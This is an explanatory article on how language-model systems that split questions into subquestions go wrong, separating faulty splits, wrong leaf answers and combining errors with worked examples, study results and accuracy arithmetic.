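# Faulty Splits and Faulty Answers as Sources of Error in Problem Decomposition

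## How a problem is split, answered and recombined, and where it can go wrong

Problem decomposition means breaking a question into smaller ones, answering each, and combining the answers. It is used when a question is too hard or too long to answer in one go. Many language-model systems now work this way. One model chooses the smaller questions, other models (or other copies of the same one) look up or work out the answers, and a last step writes the reply. When the reply is wrong, the first model may have chosen the wrong questions, or the others may have answered good questions badly. These two faults look alike from the reply alone, but they need different repairs.

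The root question is the question someone wants answered. A split is the choice of subquestions for one question, and the decomposer is the person or model that makes that choice. A leaf is a subquestion that the answerer, also a person or model, answers directly without a further split. The combining step turns the answers to subquestions into an answer to their parent question. All the questions together form a decomposition tree, and a trace records every split, answer and combining step in one run.

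### A wrong answer built from correct lookups

*Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) prints two traces for the same root question: who was the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton? In the system, a decomposer sends out subquestions, an answerer searches a copy of Wikipedia for each one, and a separate model writes the final answer. The traces differ only in the decomposer, and both use a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the answerer.

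In the first trace, the decomposer is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far larger model. Its first sub-question is who Hugh's father was, and the answerer returns Alexander Montgomerie. Its second is who Alexander's mother was, and the answerer returns Margaret Montgomerie, the right answer to the root question. The tree has one split and two leaves, and the combining step does little more than copy the second answer.

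In the second trace, Qwen3-1.7B does the decomposing as well. Its first sub-question is who Hugh's mother was, and the answerer correctly returns Anne Livingstone. Its second is who Anne Livingstone's parents were, and the answerer gets those right too. The final answer is Helenor Hay, who was Hugh's grandmother, but on his mother's side.

Checked against the sources, the second trace contains nothing false before its last line. "Anne Livingstone" correctly answers a subquestion about the mother, and a better answerer would have returned it too. The error is in the subquestion, because the root question called for a father at that point. Each leaf therefore has to be graded against the subquestion as the decomposer worded it. Cai and colleagues picked this case to illustrate a wider result, that a stronger decomposer raised accuracy much more than a stronger answerer did, so it doesn't show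 how often the failure happens.

### The perfect-answers test

A split passes the perfect-answers test if correct answers to all the subquestions, exactly as asked, would be enough on their own to answer the parent question. A faulty split is one that fails this test. A leaf error is a wrong answer to a leaf as it was asked. A combining error is a wrong parent answer drawn from subanswers that were correct and sufficient.

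More formally, the test applies to a parent question Q with subquestions q₁ to qₙ, whose correct answers are a₁ to aₙ. The split passes if a₁ to aₙ determine the answer to Q, and fails if one can describe two situations in which all the subanswers are the same but the answer to Q is different. The weak decomposer's split fails because, if Hugh's father had a different mother while Hugh's mother and her parents stayed the same, the subanswers would not change but the paternal grandmother would. The strong decomposer's split passes because a man's father and that father's mother together determine who his paternal grandmother was.

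The decomposer here writes its second subquestion only after seeing the first answer, so a wrong answer can make a sound split look faulty. Suppose the strong decomposer had asked for Hugh's father and the answerer had named the wrong man. The second subquestion would then have been about the wrong man's mother, and even a correct answer to it would have been useless. Applying the test to the subquestions in that trace would mean blaming the decomposer. Instead, the test has to start at the first subquestion and assume a correct answer before the second is written. Given the right father, the decomposer would have gone on to ask about Alexander, so the split is sound and the fault is a leaf error on the first subquestion.

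The word "alone" in the test matters because, if the imagined combining step could draw on anything it had ever learned, a capable enough model could ignore the subanswers and solve the root question by itself. Every split would then pass, even one with irrelevant subquestions. Real models can do this for some questions. Cai and colleagues tested two candidates for writing final answers on the 3,869 questions in their test set, without lookups. A DeepSeek model matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65 percent of them and Qwen3-32B on 18.58 percent, and they chose Qwen3-32B because its score was lower. They had already removed 256 questions that the decomposer answered without sending out any subquestions. Even with these precautions, some of the correct answers in such a system may not depend on the split.

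The combining step still needs some outside knowledge, such as the fact that a paternal grandmother is a father's mother or, in other problems, how to add. A workable rule is to allow the meanings of words, logic and arithmetic, and to exclude facts about the particular case. The distinction is not always clear, so two people who apply the test to the same split should first agree on what background knowledge they allow.

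The same definition works for larger trees, because the test takes one split at a time. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches a tree for comparing two designs of a public transit system. The top split has subquestions on usefulness, total cost and risks. The usefulness subquestion splits again into the needs that each design serves, its capacity and likely use, and its general performance, and some of those split further. To judge the top split, one supposes that the comparison of usefulness is right, however it was reached, and asks whether the root's answer follows. If the comparison is in fact wrong, the search for the fault starts again in its subtree, which is the usefulness subquestion and everything below it. The same three places for error appear in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer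 Reasoning* (2025), where the formula for expected accuracy multiplies a term for splitting, a term for merging and a term for each subproblem.

The test is also somewhat harder to apply to the transit example. As Christiano and colleagues point out, combining the subanswers requires value judgements, such as how to weigh one benefit against another. Two planners could hold the same correct subanswers and still prefer different designs. The weighting must therefore be either a separate subquestion or background that whoever applies the test takes as given. Otherwise every split of such a question is faulty by definition, and the term is no longer useful.

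### One wrong total from three different faults

An invented example shows the three faults side by side. A club treasurer wants to know what a day trip will cost. Tickets cost £120, the coach £60 and lunch £20, so the correct total is £200. Each run below gives £180.

| Fault | Subquestions | Answers | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty split | Tickets? Coach? | £120, £60 | £180 |
| Leaf error | Tickets? Coach? Lunch? | £100, £60, £20 | £180 |
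| Combining error | Tickets? Coach? Lunch? | £120, £60, £20 | £180 |

A treasurer who sees only the total cannot tell which of these errors occurred. If the split left out lunch, asking about the tickets again returns £120 however good the source, and the total stays wrong until somebody adds a question about lunch. A better answer to the ticket subquestion fixes a leaf error there, and redoing the sum fixes a combining error.

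The run with the faulty split gives a wrong total but contains no combining error. £180 is the correct sum of what the combining step received, and the definition counts a combining error only where the subanswers were sufficient. A more careful combining step might have detected that lunch was missing and returned a useful warning instead of a total, but the treasurer would still lack the number. The same is true of the step that produced Helenor Hay.

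Faults can also cancel out. Suppose the treasurer forgets lunch and the ticket office quotes £140 by mistake. The total is then £200, which is right, and neither fault shows. So you can't tell from the root answer alone whether the split was sound.

### Why each subquestion gets a fresh context

A language model's context is the text available to it when it writes. In the system of Cai and colleagues, each subquestion goes to the answerer in a fresh context, without the root question or the other subquestions. The answerer returns a short report with an answer and a few snippets of evidence. The model that writes the final answer receives the root question, the subquestions and the reports, but not the decomposer's reasoning or the passages that the answerer read.

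Without this separation, an answerer could compensate for a faulty split and leave little sign of it. Hugh Montgomerie spent much of his childhood with his grandmother Margaret, the widowed Countess of Winton, whom the root question is about. If an answerer looking for his mother could also see the root question, it might come across that fact and add it to the report. The final answer would be right, and the decomposer would get credit for a split that could not have produced it. Separate contexts make this much less likely, so a faulty split is more likely to show up as a wrong answer.

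Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of separate contexts. In their method, factored decomposition, the model first lists subquestions, some of which refer to the answers to others. It answers those that don't depend on other answers, each in an isolated context, then rewrites the list with the new answers filled in. It repeats these steps until it signals that it has enough answers, then answers the original question using the collected subquestions and subanswers. For comparison, the researchers had the same model write subquestions and answers in one continuous context and, separately, reason freely step by step (chain of thought).

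When the prompt contained something that pushed towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with subquestions answered in separate contexts, by 16.0 with subquestions in a single context and by 11.3 with chain of thought. Separate contexts probably helped because the model could not use a hint that was absent from the context in which it answered. However, they lowered accuracy on ordinary questions. Over 1,200 questions from four question sets, separate contexts gave 81.8 percent correct, against 85.6 for the single context and 86.0 for chain of thought. The model dates from 2023, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to current models.

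Some of the difficulty comes from how subquestions are worded. A subquestion answered in a fresh context has to make sense by itself, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues had to revise the worked examples in their prompt partly because the model kept writing subquestions that did not. For example, "Where was she born?" can't be answered without the root question, which shows who "she" is.

### Overseeing work by its pieces

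Researchers in AI safety took up decomposition because people may have to supervise systems whose work they cannot judge as a whole but might be able to judge in pieces. *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research group Ought, presents the idea as a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question and can hand up to a hundred tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants of its own, and so on down. Factored cognition is the general name for breaking reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks like this. A tutorial by Ought, also titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts systems in which people supervise the individual steps of reasoning with systems in which they supervise only final results, and treats decomposition as a precondition for supervising the steps.

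Iterated amplification turns the thought experiment into a training method. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a person takes a question and picks a subquestion, which a copy of the current model answers. After several such rounds, the person writes an answer to the original question. The model then trains on the answers that the person and the copies reached together, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Because training discards the tree of subquestions, a wrong answer that came from a faulty split looks like any other answer in the training data.

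All this assumes that a person given a piece of a task can identify the smaller components that make it up. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states this assumption explicitly and gives the example of defending a network of servers and routers. The person splits the task into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways those attacks might interact. If the person leaves out the interactions, the split fails the perfect-answers test, because even flawless reports on the servers and the routers would not cover an attack that needs both.

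The early experiments left this assumption untested. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, and a hand-written program chose the subquestions. They acknowledge that the results provide no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They also set a lower bar for a split than the perfect-answers test does. For training, they argue, the subanswers only need to help "at all", because a team that does slightly better than a single copy of the model still gives that model something to learn from. That is a fair point about training, but someone who has to rely on one particular answer needs more, because a split can help on average and still leave out what decides that case.

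Ought (2020) tried to apply something very close to the perfect-answers test and found it hard. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert, made a claim about each review that was clearly true or clearly false, and built a small tree of subclaims and quotations to support it. Other experts added quotations as rebuttals. Each participant then judged a single step without seeing the rest. Some saw the root claim with its subclaims and had to say how likely the root claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations, which is closer to checking a leaf.

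At one acceptance threshold, the judges accepted a false root claim in nine of the 49 trees. In eight of the nine, they had overlooked that part of a claim or subclaim had no evidence behind it. One root claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer stressed the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The root claim was false because what excited the reviewer was the film's artistic treatment of history, but the subclaims could all still be true. The judges did not notice that a subclaim was missing, and the expert who wrote the rebuttal could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review and no quotation could show it.

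## The kinds of faulty split and how each shows in a trace

The missing subclaim in Ought's experiment is one kind of faulty split. Other splits fail because a subquestion is about the wrong thing, because the pieces don't fit together, or because a subquestion loses its meaning without the root question. Every leaf answer may be correct, so the signs are mostly in the wording of the subquestions and in whatever the combining step had to add to the subanswers.

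### A missing case

Suppose a visitor asks whether a museum is open every day of the Easter weekend. The decomposer asks about Friday, Saturday and Sunday but omits Easter Monday, when the museum is closed. The answerer correctly finds that the museum is open on the other three days, so the final answer is yes, which is wrong. The split fails the perfect-answers test because the three subanswers would be the same whether or not the museum opened on Monday.

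When a split leaves out part of a set, the answers in the trace look fine. The fault shows in a root question that covers the whole set, often with a word such as "every", "total", "none" or "cheapest", above subquestions that cover only part of it. If the set has a known list of members, such as the days of a weekend, a reader can check the subquestions against that list. There is no such list for the ways a machine can fail, so a reader has to notice the gap unaided.

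In a set of experiments reported in *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found that people are bad at this. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts possible failures into categories. Engineers use fault trees to assess systems such as nuclear reactors. The tree in the experiments listed reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. One group of 93 people saw the full tree, while two smaller groups of students saw trees that lacked three of the six named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would account for. The instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

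Readers who noticed the gap should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, including those of a repeat with professional car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Who judged | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that would match the full tree | Part of the missing share that moved |
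|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Most of the missing share went to the remaining branches. For example, among the students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent. The benchmark in each row comes from other people who saw the full tree, so the experiment measures how consistent the judgements were, not how often cars fail for each reason.

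Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since on the same pruned tree the mechanics moved 41 percent of the missing share and the students moved 16 percent. But the groups of mechanics were small (13 saw the full tree), so the size of the difference is uncertain. A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, similarly found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased but still failed to adjust completely.

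It is less clear why the share doesn't change. Slovic and colleagues favour availability as the explanation, the habit of judging something frequent when instances of it come easily to mind. Causes that are absent from the page don't come to mind, so people give them little weight. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives, that the categories are ambiguous and that the credibility of the list plays a part. If ambiguous categories led some students to count a corroded cable as a battery problem, for instance, part of the rise in the battery's share would reflect how they classified causes rather than a failure to think of the missing ones.

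Whatever the cause, a catch-all subquestion such as "Is there anything else?" is weak evidence that a split is complete. The participants had a catch-all branch and a warning, but still greatly underestimated how many failures belonged there. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall than did people who saw the full tree. A missing branch can therefore lower the overall estimate of a risk as well as distort its breakdown. The experiments tested people estimating frequencies, so they don't establish whether a language model reading its own list of subquestions would overlook missing branches in the same way.

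### A wrong framing or a misread relation

In this kind of faulty split, the decomposer asks for a fact close to, but different from, the one needed to answer the root question. Suppose the root question is how many years after a bridge opened the town built its tollhouse. The bridge opened in 1876 and the town built the tollhouse in 1880, so the right answer is four years. But the decomposer asks when work on the bridge began (1871) and when the town built the tollhouse, so the final answer is nine years.

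The sign of this fault is a changed word. Here "began" has replaced "opened", just as "mother" replaced "father" in the paternal-grandmother trace. Such changes are easy to miss because the trace is complete and consistent, and gives a good answer to a slightly different question. A simple way to catch them is to cover up the root question and write down the question that the subquestions seem to serve. In the bridge example, that question is "How many years after work on the bridge began did the town build the tollhouse?", which is obviously different from the root question.

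Sometimes all the subquestions rest on the same false assumption. For example, a shop owner asks why sales fell in March, and the decomposer asks what changed that month in prices, staffing and advertising. If sales didn't fall, and the March figures are just missing a week of receipts, no answer to these subquestions will reveal the mistake. The trace then tends to contain several empty leaves ("no change found"). A single empty leaf may just mean that the answerer searched badly, but when most of the leaves under one split are empty, it's worth checking the assumption they share before running the answerer again.

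### Pieces that don't combine

Ann and Ben want to meet for an hour this week. The decomposer splits the question of whether they can into whether Ann has a free hour and whether Ben has one. Both do, so the final answer is that they can meet. But Ann is free only on Tuesday and Ben only on Thursday. The subquestions are relevant and cover both people, but the split leaves out whether Ann and Ben are free at the same time, which the root question depends on.

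The same fault has appeared in safety engineering. Slovic and colleagues say that experts overlook "common-mode failures", in which one event disables several systems that were supposed to be independent. Their example is the nuclear reactor at Browns Ferry, Alabama, where the safety systems' electrical cables ran too close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems.

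A split by component can't capture this. Suppose the root question is how likely all five systems are to fail in the same year, the decomposer asks for each system's probability of failing that year, and the correct answer to each subquestion is 1 in 100. If the systems fail independently, the probability that all five fail is (1/100)⁵, or one in ten billion. If every failure comes from one shared cause, such as a fire in a common cable duct, all five fail together and the probability is 1 in 100. The subanswers are the same in both cases, but the root answers differ by a factor of a hundred million. The split therefore fails the perfect-answers test, and more precise estimates for the individual systems would not help. It needs another subquestion about what could disable several systems at once.

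A dropped dependency shows in a trace when the step that combines the pieces introduces an assumption. That step may multiply probabilities, add effects that could overlap, or treat two separate yeses as a yes to both together. The assumption is sometimes explicit, in a phrase such as "assuming these are independent", but often the arithmetic is the only clue.

A dropped fact shows up in a similar way. Suppose someone asks whether a suitcase is light enough for a flight. The subquestions are what the suitcase weighs (21 kilograms) and which airline runs the flight. The final answer is yes, because the limit is 23 kilograms, but no leaf supplied that limit. The model that wrote the answer probably used a common figure from memory, which may well be right. The split is still faulty, because the limit on this flight is a fact about the particular case, not background knowledge. Tracing each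 name, date and number in the final answer back to a leaf can reveal such gaps. Anything without a source either came from the model's memory or was made up.

### A subquestion that is ambiguous on its own

Suppose the root question is whether Paris, Texas, had more people than Waco in 1950. The decomposer produces the sub-question "How many people lived in Paris in 1950?", and the answerer, which receives only that sentence, returns the population of the French capital. The fault is in the sub-question, since most people given it without context would answer the same way.

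An ambiguous subquestion has no single correct answer, so the perfect-answers test has to be applied to each reading that a sensible person might give the subquestion without having seen the root question. If the split fails under any of these readings, the fault is in the split. If it fails only under a far-fetched reading, and the answerer chose that reading, the result can fairly be called a leaf error.

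An ambiguous subquestion may contain a pronoun, or a name less specific than the one in the root question. The leaf's report may describe a different person or place from the one the root is about, or give a number of the wrong order of magnitude. Running the same leaf several times can also reveal the ambiguity, since the answers tend to differ while each is defensible. Answers can also vary because the answerer doesn't know, so one has to check whether they fit different readings of the subquestion.

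A subquestion can also be too open without containing any ambiguous word. Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, found this problem in their subquestions for QASC, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts. They had written the subquestions by intuition, without reference to the context, and some were so open-ended that models found them hard to answer. An invented example is "What can heavy rain do?", asked to help explain why a hillside lost its soil. "Fill a reservoir" is a correct answer but doesn't help explain the soil loss. The trace then shows a correct leaf answer that no later step uses.

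### When the first step brings back too little

Patel and colleagues wrote subquestions by hand for 50 questions from each of eight question sets, which covered reading comprehension, mathematics, multiple choice and questions that require a strategy. They gave the subquestions to GPT-3 and to versions of RoBERTa, a much smaller model, with a separate calculator for the arithmetic. Scores improved by about 24 percent for GPT-3 and 29 percent for RoBERTa compared with asking the original questions directly. The researchers also checked answers by hand and found that using the subquestions had corrected more than 60 percent of the original errors.

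The remaining errors fell into two general types. In one, the model picked the wrong stretch of text as its answer. In the other, the first step failed to collect all possible answers and often missed the correct one, so the later steps could not find it.

Whether that second type is a leaf error or a faulty split depends on what the first subquestion asked for. Suppose a match report lists touchdowns by Reed and Okafor in the first half and a longer one by Lind in the second half. The root question is who scored the longest touchdown. The second step picks the longest from whatever the first step returned, so it picks the wrong player in each row below.

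| First subquestion | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Which players scored touchdowns? | Reed, Okafor | Leaf error: the answer leaves out Lind |
| Name a player who scored a touchdown. | Reed | Faulty split: one name is a full answer |
| Which players scored touchdowns in the first half? | Reed, Okafor | Faulty split: no subquestion covers the second half |
| Who scored a touchdown? | Reed | Faulty split: the wording allows one name or all |

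People are likely to argue over the last row. The answerer did not know the root question, so one name was a natural reply to "who", even if someone who knows the root question will feel that it obviously meant everybody. This counts as a faulty split for the same reason as the question about Paris. Patel and colleagues note among their limitations that a chain may end in a wrong answer when a subquestion has more than one correct answer. Adding "list all" to the subquestion removes the ambiguity, because an incomplete list is then wrong.

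Even a clear leaf error of this kind can be easier to fix by changing the split. The RoBERTa model that answered most of the reading questions had learned to answer by copying a span of text from a passage. If the three names are scattered over three paragraphs, it can't return them all, however clear the subquestion. The definition still makes this a leaf error, because a correct answer to the subquestion would have been enough. But asking about each paragraph separately would be easier than replacing the model. Patel and colleagues, who had designed their subquestions for GPT-3, similarly expected RoBERTa to gain more from finer ones that it could answer from a single span.

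Choosing the wrong arithmetic operation is another borderline case. When the researchers had GPT-3 write the subquestions itself, it often chose the wrong operation for the last one. Suppose a basket holds 12 apples and 5 pears, and the root question is how many more apples than pears there are. The decomposer asks for the number of apples, then the number of pears, and then tells the calculator to add them, which gives 17 instead of 7. Both counts are correct and together they determine the answer, so under the definitions this is a combining error, even though the decomposer wrote the instruction to add. In systems where the decomposer specifies the last calculation in advance, whoever reads the trace should record which component wrote the faulty step as well as the kind of fault, because the decomposer's instructions may need fixing.

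### A split that passes the test and helps nobody

One way to work out 23 × 14 is to ask for 20 × 14 and 3 × 14 and add the answers, 280 and 42, to get 322. Another is to ask for 46 × 14 and halve the answer. Both splits pass the perfect-answers test, but the second leaves a subquestion at least as hard as the original question. In the extreme case, the decomposer can repeat the root question word for word as its only subquestion and still pass the test.

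So the test checks only sufficiency, and a split that passes it may be useless. Such a split isn't faulty in the sense defined here, but it often leads to a wrong answer, which then shows up as a leaf error. An analyst who only counts faults will conclude that the answerer is weak. A better answerer would fix the problem, but only because it could have answered the root question without any split.

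When a split produces a subquestion no easier than its parent, the trace may show one leaf that closely resembles the parent, or one that takes up nearly all the searching and computing time while the other leaves are trivial. If the answerer can split questions further, the tree may grow deeper without the subquestions getting any easier. Close resemblance is only a hint, though, because rewording a question sometimes helps a great deal. Many people who can't see how to prove that there are infinitely many primes do better when asked how to construct a new prime from any finite list of primes, which is essentially the same problem. A more reliable check is to give the answerer the parent and the subquestion separately, several times each, and see whether it does better on the subquestion.

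Patel and colleagues compared questions with two to five subquestions in two of their question sets and found no direct relation between the number of subquestions and final performance. Each extra subquestion made the work simpler but added another place for an error. They also point out that some questions, such as which country New York is in, are hard to break down at all.

### Whether choosing the split is the hard part

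Some critics of factored cognition suspect that hard problems will mostly be split in useless ways. They argue that choosing a good split takes most of the understanding needed to solve the problem, so anyone who can choose one gains little by delegating the pieces. They cite companies, which often divide mental work badly despite having every incentive to do it well. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but the critics expect an owner who also knows the law to write a better contract than the two together. An owner who doesn't know the law can't list in advance every wish that a clause might affect, and the lawyer doesn't know which wishes to ask about.

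Engineering projects have the same difficulty. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be to change the algorithm that uses its output. A team that has split the project into a laser task and a software task can miss this, because the solution lies outside the task where the problem appeared. Engineers on such teams therefore spend much of their time explaining their parts to one another, and end up with overlapping knowledge of the whole. Assistants who each see one subquestion in a fresh context can't build up this shared knowledge.

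In a simple model, a person's progress on a question starts at 1, and the question is solved once progress reaches its difficulty, d. A person who understands a problem better asks better subquestions, so suppose that each answer adds a fixed fraction c of the progress so far. After t subquestions, progress is (1 + c)ᵗ. With c at 0.1, progress is about 6.7 after twenty subquestions and almost 13,800 after a hundred. Someone who works on a problem for years can ask and answer many thousands of subquestions, one after another, but an assistant with fifteen minutes can get through only a few and will fail above some level of difficulty even if every subanswer is perfect.

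The assistant could ask another assistant which subquestion to ask next, but to reply usefully, the second assistant would need everything the first has understood so far, and the first would have to write it all out. The model is only an illustration, since nobody has measured c, and a single subanswer that sums up many hours of other people's work might be worth far more than a tenth of the progress so far. But it does reveal an assumption behind the perfect-answers test, that somebody could think of the right subquestions.

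Ought ran a related experiment as a relay. The first participant worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for about five minutes and left notes in a shared document for the next participant, who did the same, and so on. One participant reported that people spent most of their time catching up and often repeated earlier work. Eventually somebody would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in one turn.

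One reply from defenders of decomposition is that companies suffer from conflicts of interest, whereas copies of one person or model would share a goal. Economic theory does trace many of the inefficiencies of organisations to such conflicts. But critics answer that small start-ups still have trouble coordinating even when their staff broadly agree on the goal, and the faults in this section support that answer. The decomposer who forgot Easter Monday and the students who overlooked half a fault tree had no hidden agenda, so a shared goal would not have prevented their mistakes.

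A better reply is that a model can learn a procedure once and apply it everywhere. A company has to train every employee, so an elaborate procedure requires more training as the staff grows. If one model fills every role, the work of developing the procedure stays the same however large the tree becomes. At least one prominent critic accepts this. The prompt revision by Radhakrishnan and colleagues is a small example, since one change applied to every question. Such a procedure should help most with faults that recur in the same form, such as pronouns or a missing "list all". It is less likely to help with a dependency peculiar to one problem.

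Defenders also argue that scale makes it possible to use methods that no company could afford. If every assistant can consult two more, a hundred levels give roughly 2¹⁰⁰ assistants, far more than any human organisation has. Critics reply that organisations tend to get worse as they grow. Neither side has evidence from anything near that size. Extra assistants help with faulty splits only if some of them look for better subquestions, because no number of correct answers about the separate cooling systems will reveal the shared cables.

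Published results give some support to the critics' claim that choosing the split is hard, but they count against the claim that delegation gains little. In the 2022 study, GPT-3 often failed to produce coherent splits, and people had to write them. In the system of Cai and colleagues, a stronger decomposer helped much more than a stronger answerer. But once GPT-3 had good subquestions, it answered much better than it did unaided (although part of the gain on the mathematics questions may come from the calculator), and Cai and colleagues got by with a small, cheap answerer. If anything, when the split is hard and the subquestions are easy, that is a good reason to delegate the subquestions.

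These experiments used questions that could be split at fairly obvious points, such as a calculation or a step from one person to a relative. We can learn little from them about contracts, lasers or other problems where the pieces interact in ways nobody knows beforehand, and the critics could plausibly be right about those. The relay can't settle the dispute either, because both sides expected it to fail. One defender predicted before it began that a later participant might well ignore the earlier notes and just solve the puzzle, and he has since said he would have been much more optimistic if each person had had half an hour. A better test would be to have people who are new to a subject solve the hardest exercise in its textbook by passing subquestions to one another, with thirty minutes each. At least one sceptic thinks there is no more than a 15 percent chance that Ought will demonstrate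 something like this.

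## Why a faulty split near the top spoils what lies below it

Even a decomposer that rarely chooses the wrong subquestions will do so somewhere in a large tree. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* gives a formula for how this risk combines with the risks at the other steps. For a parent question with n subquestions, the formula is

P = S × C × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

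P is the probability that the parent question gets the right answer, S that the split is correct, C that the combining step is correct, and P₁ to Pₙ that the subquestions get right answers. For a leaf, Pᵢ is the answerer's accuracy, and for a subquestion that splits again, it comes from the same formula applied one level down. The root's accuracy is therefore the product of the accuracies of every split, leaf and combining step in the tree. This assumes that errors are independent and that any single error makes the root answer wrong, which isn't always true.

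Splitting beats a direct attempt at the parent question only if two conditions hold. First, S × C must be greater than the accuracy of the direct attempt, because multiplying by the accuracies of the subquestions can't raise the product. If the answerer gets the parent right 90 percent of the time, and the split and the combining step are each 95 percent accurate, then even perfect answers to the subquestions would raise accuracy only to 90.25 percent. Second, every subquestion must be easier for the answerer than the parent. This rules out computing 23 × 14 by asking for 46 × 14 and halving it, although that split passes the perfect-answers test.

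Splitting a problem can meet both conditions and still be less accurate than attempting it directly. Suppose a direct attempt succeeds half the time, the split is 95 percent accurate, combining is perfect, and each of the two leaves is right 70 percent of the time. The tree is then right 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 47 percent, of the time.

### Measured accuracies for each kind of step

The researchers measured these accuracies on a simple task in which Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, had to write out the letter at a given position in each word in a list. It could split the list into shorter lists, do each one separately and join the results. The prompt contained worked examples of the same task in one set-up and of different tasks in the other. Each row below covers 100 lists, and the figures for splits, leaves and combining steps are averages over all steps of that kind in the trees.

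| Worked examples | Words in list | Splits correct | Leaves correct | Combining steps correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 20 | 100% | 98% | 97% | 85% |
| Same task | 50 | 100% | 98% | 97% | 80% |
| Same task | 90 | 94% | 87% | 94% | 45% |
| Other tasks | 20 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| Other tasks | 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| Other tasks | 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |

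With examples from other tasks, only 11 percent of the final answers for 90-word lists were right. Every split was correct, but small error rates in the other steps had compounded. For 20-word lists in the same set-up, the system made ten model calls per list, consistent with a tree of three splits, four leaves and three combining steps. For that tree, the formula predicts that 0.92⁴ × 0.96³, or about 63 percent, of the final answers would be right. The measured figure was 71 percent. With only 100 lists, chance could explain part of the gap, and the combining steps may also have corrected some mistakes.

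Faulty splits appeared only in the 90-word lists with same-task examples, where the leaf answers also got worse. The decomposer may have contributed to those leaf errors. The system made about 20 calls per 50-word list but fewer than 10 per 90-word list, so the decomposer stopped splitting earlier and left longer lists for the answerer. The formula has no separate term for stopping too early, so these errors are counted as leaf errors.

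Splitting did help on long lists. The best alternative was to make several direct attempts and choose the most consistent answer. Splitting began to outperform it at a list length somewhere between 20 and 50 words with same-task examples, and between 10 and 20 words with the others. But cutting a list into shorter lists is about the easiest kind of split, so the near-perfect figures for splits are a poor guide to harder questions.

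### A tree with seven splits and eight leaves

In the formula, a step that is 95 percent accurate lowers the root's accuracy by a twentieth, whether it is a split or a leaf and wherever it sits in the tree.

In a hypothetical tree, the root question splits into two subquestions, each of those into two more, and each of those into two leaves, for a total of seven splits and eight leaves. The example assumes that combining is perfect and errors are independent.

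| Accuracy of each split | Accuracy of each leaf | Accuracy of the root |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 46% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 69% |
| 95% | 100% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 66% |

If the splits stay at 95 percent accuracy, even a perfect answerer can't raise the root's accuracy above about 70 percent, because 0.95⁷ is about 0.70. Leaves that stay at 95 percent impose a similar ceiling of about 66 percent, which is slightly lower only because there is one more leaf than there are splits. The arithmetic alone therefore gives no reason to improve the splits first, and the choice depends on how much effort each would take to improve.

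The ceiling set by the splits also depends on the shape of the tree. If each question has two subquestions, a tree with sixteen leaves needs fifteen splits, and the ceiling falls to 46 percent. If each has four, the tree needs only five splits, and the ceiling is 77 percent. This assumes that a four-way split is as reliable as a two-way split, which is doubtful because the decomposer has more pieces to get right.

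### Voting on answers to the wrong question

A cheap way to improve the leaves is to ask each subquestion several times and let the answers vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a version in which the model keeps answering until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

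pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each answer to a leaf is right 95 percent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes raises the leaf's accuracy to 99.985 percent. Reaching that lead takes about 3.3 answers on average, so the eight leaves in the invented tree would need about 27 short answers instead of 8. The root's accuracy would rise from 46 to almost 70 percent.

MAKER, the system that Meyerson and colleagues built, takes this much further. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made each move a separate subtask with its own vote, and gave the model only the information needed for that move. It also threw out responses with warning signs such as bad formatting, on the theory that a model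 that makes formatting mistakes may have made reasoning mistakes too. It finished the puzzle without an error, and fairly small models were good enough.

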